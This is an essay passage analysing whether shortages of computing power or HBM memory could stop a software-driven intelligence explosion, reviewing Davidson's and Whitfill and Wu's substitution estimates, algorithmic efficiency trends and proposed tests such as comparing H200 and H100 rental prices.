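The research organisation Epoch AI used an estimate of σ = 0.7, from American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. He added that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

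Davidson also objects that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. The compression example works this way, because compression lets the same HBM hold more copies of a model.

A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that these get bigger as fast as algorithms improve. Davidson replied that the world's computing power allows fewer such experiments than it did ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good point, but many more researchers joined the field in those years, which may have hidden a slowdown.

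Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, 1,000 times as much labour would make progress 10 to 32 times as fast, so a shortage of hardware would slow the early stages but not stop them. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### An attempt to measure substitution in AI labs

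In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

The first model treats computing power as the input. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes, with an estimate of σ = 2.58. The second model's input is the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew, but companies kept paying for them instead of relying on extra staff. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the second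 model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, AI researchers could cause a software explosion on fixed hardware, as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each advance to make the next percentage gain easier. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

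Neither estimate is reliable. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, however much computing power each experiment needed. That lowers the estimate of σ whether or not the number was really constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

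The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. A value below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but by the formula above, σ = 0.89 would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast.

### How quickly software has become more efficient

Past improvements in software have been large, but estimates of them vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to efficiency multiplying by 1.8 to 5.3 each year, or by 20 to 4,000 over five years.

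Even the low end is faster than TrendForce's forecast for HBM, growth of 1.5 to 1.6 times in 2027. But these gains are in arithmetic operations, and a method that saves operations does not necessarily save memory. Models that write long chains of reasoning, for example, have to store numbers for every token they write. If the gains applied equally to memory, software would contribute more than new factories.

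The historical gains also came from researchers who had more computing power every year, so those gains do not show what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount. Direct evidence about AI systems improving AI is still modest. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

Recent growth models do not settle whether memory chips limit the speed of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour and computing power for experiments, training and running models among the possible bottlenecks. HBM is part of the hardware for all three uses, so a shortage could affect each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside bottlenecks in training and experiments and examines only when AI labour can replace human labour.

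### What would show that memory is the limit

High prices alone cannot show that memory is limiting AI progress, because processors and electricity can be scarce at the same time. Stockpiles of unused hardware would be more informative. If memory is the limit, finished processor chips should be piling up for lack of HBM. If electricity is the limit, complete servers should be sitting unused in warehouses.

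Rental prices could show how much extra memory is worth to customers. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but has 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80 and reads it about 43 per cent faster. Customers should pay much more to rent an H200 if memory is their main constraint, and nearly the same if arithmetic speed is.

Both tests concern the supply of AI in general, but self-improvement depends on what happens inside the laboratories. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure how well labour replaces computing power. A company could run a similar trial for memory by giving some research teams processors with more HBM and others a larger number of ordinary processors, then comparing how much each group improved its algorithms.
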